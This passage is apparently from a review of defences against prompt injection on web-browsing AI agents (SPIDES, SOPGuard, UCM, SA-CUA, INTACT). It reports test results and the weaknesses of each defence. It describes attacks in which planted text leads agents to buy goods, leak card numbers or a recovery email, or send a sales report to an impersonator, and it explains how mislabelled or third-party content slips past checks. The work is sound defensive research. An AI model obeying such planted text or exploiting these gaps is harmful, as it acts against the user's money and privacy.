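| "Aurora Buds, £79.00" | Trusted | Anyone | The text |
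| The latest review | Untrusted | Anyone | A variable |
| The saved card number | Trusted | The user and the shop | A variable |

Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the earbuds if they cost less than £80. The model can see the price, so it doesn't need to reveal the review. It may reveal the card details to check that it is using the right card. This limits the context's readers to the user and the shop, but the context remains trusted. When the agent clicks "Buy", no untrusted text has influenced the decision, and the harness allows the purchase.

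Suppose the user wants the earbuds only if the latest review is good. A quarantined model can judge the review, but its answer is also hidden and untrusted. To act on the answer, the planning model has to reveal it, which makes the context untrusted. The next click on "Buy" then requires the user's approval. SPIDES requires this approval even if the review is honest, because it can't distinguish honest reviews from deceptive ones.

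The attacker might instead want the card number. Suppose the model has revealed both the review and the card, and then tries to type the number into a form on the attacker's site. The rule for forms would allow this if either the context were trusted or the attacker's site were among the card's permitted readers. Neither is true, so the harness stops the agent and asks the user. The agent could still type the number into a form on the shop's own site, but it would need approval to submit the form.

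The same rules don't protect the user from the model's own mistakes. While the context is trusted, SPIDES lets the agent send private data to any site, on the reasoning that no attacker influenced the decision. An agent that misunderstood its task could therefore post private details in the wrong place without prompting the user. No attacker was involved when Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access to the wrong billing account in Hossen's tests, so a check for untrusted influence might have allowed that request too.

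### What happened in the tests

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed collection of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They labelled the pages of the 16 sites on the user's trusted list. The tests used 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between origins, and 56 attacks, half aimed at causing an unauthorised action and half at stealing data. They ran every task and attack five times with each of five models.

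SPIDES let through none of the attacks. SOPGuard let through 53.2% to 73.2%, depending on the model, and UCM let through 4.6% to 6.8%.

The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed. Each figure is a weighted average of two reported rates, one for tasks that depended on hidden data and one for tasks that did not.

| Model | No defence | SPIDES | SOPGuard | UCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
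| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 93% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 58% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 66% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 90% | 56% |

SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with it than without any defence, because Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked some responses when the model could see credentials or phishing messages. SPIDES prevented some of these blocks by hiding that material from the planning model. SPIDES also roughly doubled the cost per task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

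### Why the worst-case attacker matters

In 50 of the 56 attacks, once the planted text reached the planning model, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a fixed series of actions that served the attacker. This follows the pessimistic assumption described earlier, that the attacker writes the model's output, so these attacks didn't test whether a model would fall for the text.

The 53.2% to 73.2% for SOPGuard is therefore the attack success rate when the model offers no resistance, not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. Attacks would succeed much less often against a model that resists most planted instructions. The same assumption makes the zero for SPIDES more useful, because that result doesn't depend on the model's resistance.

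The other six attacks planted false data instead of instructions. The researchers couldn't predict how each model would use the data, so they let the models respond normally. All of UCM's failures were in this group, where 43.3% to 63.3% of attacks succeeded. UCM's overall rate is low because the benchmark contains few such attacks. If half the attacks had used false data, the overall rate would have been roughly 22% to 32%, assuming the same success rates within each group.

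The zero for SPIDES also depends on a simulated user who, when asked for approval, refused every request that the attacker had influenced. In the approval study described earlier, volunteers approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even with the clearest prompt. Some attacks that SPIDES catches would therefore succeed in practice, because a person makes the final decision.

This makes the number of approval prompts important. SPIDES asked for approval 1.84 times per completed task on average, and SOPGuard asked 0.22 times, partly because it doesn't check for many of the attacks. For a fairer comparison, the researchers made every system ask whenever it would otherwise fall short of SPIDES's guarantees, then counted how many tasks each could finish within a fixed number of approvals. With at most eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard and UCM on every model.

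Eight prompts per task is a generous limit, since few people would read that many carefully. The results still suggest that precise labels provide the same protection with fewer prompts.

### Does the same-origin policy need to be restored?

Zverev and colleagues support their claim that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary with two examples from their tests.

In the first example, a private message on a social network leads the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address never leaves the site, so SOPGuard didn't ask for approval and the disclosure succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES blocked the disclosure every time because the click on "Save changes" was a consequential action influenced by an untrusted message. It would have let the agent type the address into the profile, since the site was allowed to have it.

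The second example is a harmless task. The user wants to know whether a discount on a speaker is genuine, so the agent has to take the product's name from a deals site and look up the usual price on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES requested it in only four, each time for reasons unrelated to crossing origins.

The examples support the argument but omit a practical advantage of SOPGuard. Every website already has an origin, so Wang and colleagues could add their check to a browser without asking any site to change. SPIDES can make finer distinctions, but only after site operators supply the labels.

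SPIDES also can't distinguish between recipients who use the same site. It lists permitted readers by origin, so it can't allow a lawyer to receive the supply contract through the cloud drive while blocking a competitor from receiving it there. The integrity check would catch the share if planted text prompted it, but SPIDES wouldn't catch it if the model simply chose the wrong recipient.

### Missing, mistaken and dishonest labels

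The guarantee depends on correct labels. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats an element as trusted and public if it has no label and inherits none. If a developer adds a comment box and forgets to label it, strangers' comments will reach the planning model as trusted text. The opposite default would be safer but would hide more of the page.

Nikolić and colleagues tested such a mistake on UCM by leaving a single element, the one containing the attack, wrongly marked as trusted. The attack's success rate rose from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% they measured when they used no masking and only told the model to be careful. The mistake had removed UCM's guarantee, and the remaining protection came mostly from the model's caution.

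Site operators might find labelling manageable. For GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com, Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to cover all the untrusted regions. But operators would have to update the rules whenever the page design changed, and many sites have been slow to adopt simpler security measures.

A language model could write the labels instead. To keep planted text from influencing it, the researchers showed the model only the page's structure, with the text removed. In their test, the model missed between 0% and 8.5% of the kinds of untrusted element on the three sites. Seip and colleagues got much worse results on a wider range of sites, where labels produced this way left 36.7% or 44.1% of untrusted free text visible, depending on the labelling model. The two tests used different models and counted errors differently, but both found gaps that an attacker could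 look for.

The user's list of trusted sites can also be wrong. If the user leaves out their bank, SPIDES treats their balance as public information and applies the weaker rule to clicks on the bank's site. If they add a dishonest site, its operator can mark an attack as trusted text. An attacker who exploits a flaw to alter a trusted page can also change the labels.

### Agents that read screenshots

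SPIDES works with agents that read a text description of the page's structure. Many products also use screenshots, which contain no labels. Seip and colleagues built SA-CUA for agents that use screenshots. It starts with the screen's content covered and uncovers only the parts there is reason to trust.

A language model writes the uncovering rules in advance from the accessibility tree, again with the text removed. Ordinary code then applies them to each screenshot. If a rule is missing, the agent sees too little instead of too much. SA-CUA also blocks clicks in covered regions, which partly solves the problem of clicks with unknown effects.

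The agent sometimes needs covered text to do its task. Suppose the user asks it to install the Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post names one. The planning model predicts the package name without seeing the post, and ordinary code compares the prediction with the name in the post. If they match, the name becomes trusted. An attacker can make this check fail but can't get a different package through it. The agent can check an email address against the user's contact book in the same way.

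No attacks succeeded against SA-CUA in three sets of tests, but its caution made it less useful. The rules covered 56.3% or 76.9% of the trusted content on web pages, depending on the labelling model. With Qwen3.8-27B planning, SA-CUA completed 50.5% of the ordinary web tasks mentioned earlier, far more than the version of CaMeL but well below the undefended agent's 90.9%. It also can't help with a request such as "find me a laptop that meets these conditions and buy it" if only the seller can confirm the conditions. SA-CUA protects only integrity, so an agent could still reveal private information in a public post.

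Some models may resist these attacks without such restrictions. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their harder attacks on Claude Opus 5 with its normal safeguards, and it resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, each time sending a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Ten attacks are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, since the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 26%. But a user who saw only those results might reasonably prefer Opus 5 without the restrictions, because it completed every task.

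### Tracking which script wrote the text

Iqbal doubts that site owners could label their pages correctly even if they wanted to. Advertisers and other outside companies use scripts to add content while the page loads, and the owner doesn't always know what they will add. The browser treats anything these scripts add to the main page as the site's own. As a result, on 1,270 real web pages, the browser missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed.

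INTACT, the system proposed in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, records which script created or modified each element, without relying on labels from the site or judgement from a model. After choosing a section of the page, the model considers one element at a time, with the user's request and a short log of earlier steps but without the text of any other element. The harness then allows only actions that the element supports. A planted note can't get the agent to click a "Buy" button elsewhere on the page, because the model is considering only the note, which contains nothing to click. The agent also needs the user's approval before acting on any third-party element.

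Iqbal tested INTACT by planting one attack on each of 1,091 real pages and telling the model to obey instructions it found there. An ordinary planner that read the whole page at once followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% affected the plan, and the harness would have blocked those steps or asked the user about them. Almost all of these attacks used the attacker's own form fields or buttons, which the model could mistake for part of the task. The 12.8% isn't directly comparable to SPIDES's 0%, because it counts steps the model proposed, including those the user could still refuse.

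The prompts would be fairly rare. On 979 of the 1,091 pages, the ordinary task involved no third-party elements, so INTACT would not have interrupted the user. According to an AI judge, isolation removed functions the agent needed on 3.7% of tasks, but the test checked the plans without running them. INTACT also can't compare values in different elements, so it would be poorly suited to the purchasing manager's request to compare suppliers' prices. Planning took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the ordinary planner. Iqbal estimates that running more steps in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds.

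INTACT and SPIDES have different weaknesses. SPIDES can mark a Reddit comment as untrusted if Reddit labels it, but may miss text that an advertiser's script adds later. INTACT would catch the advertiser's text, but it trusts whatever the site itself delivers, which would normally include the comment. INTACT would still keep the comment from directing the agent to other parts of the page. But if the comment contained a link, the agent might follow it without asking, and INTACT isn't designed to stop attacks that continue on a second page.
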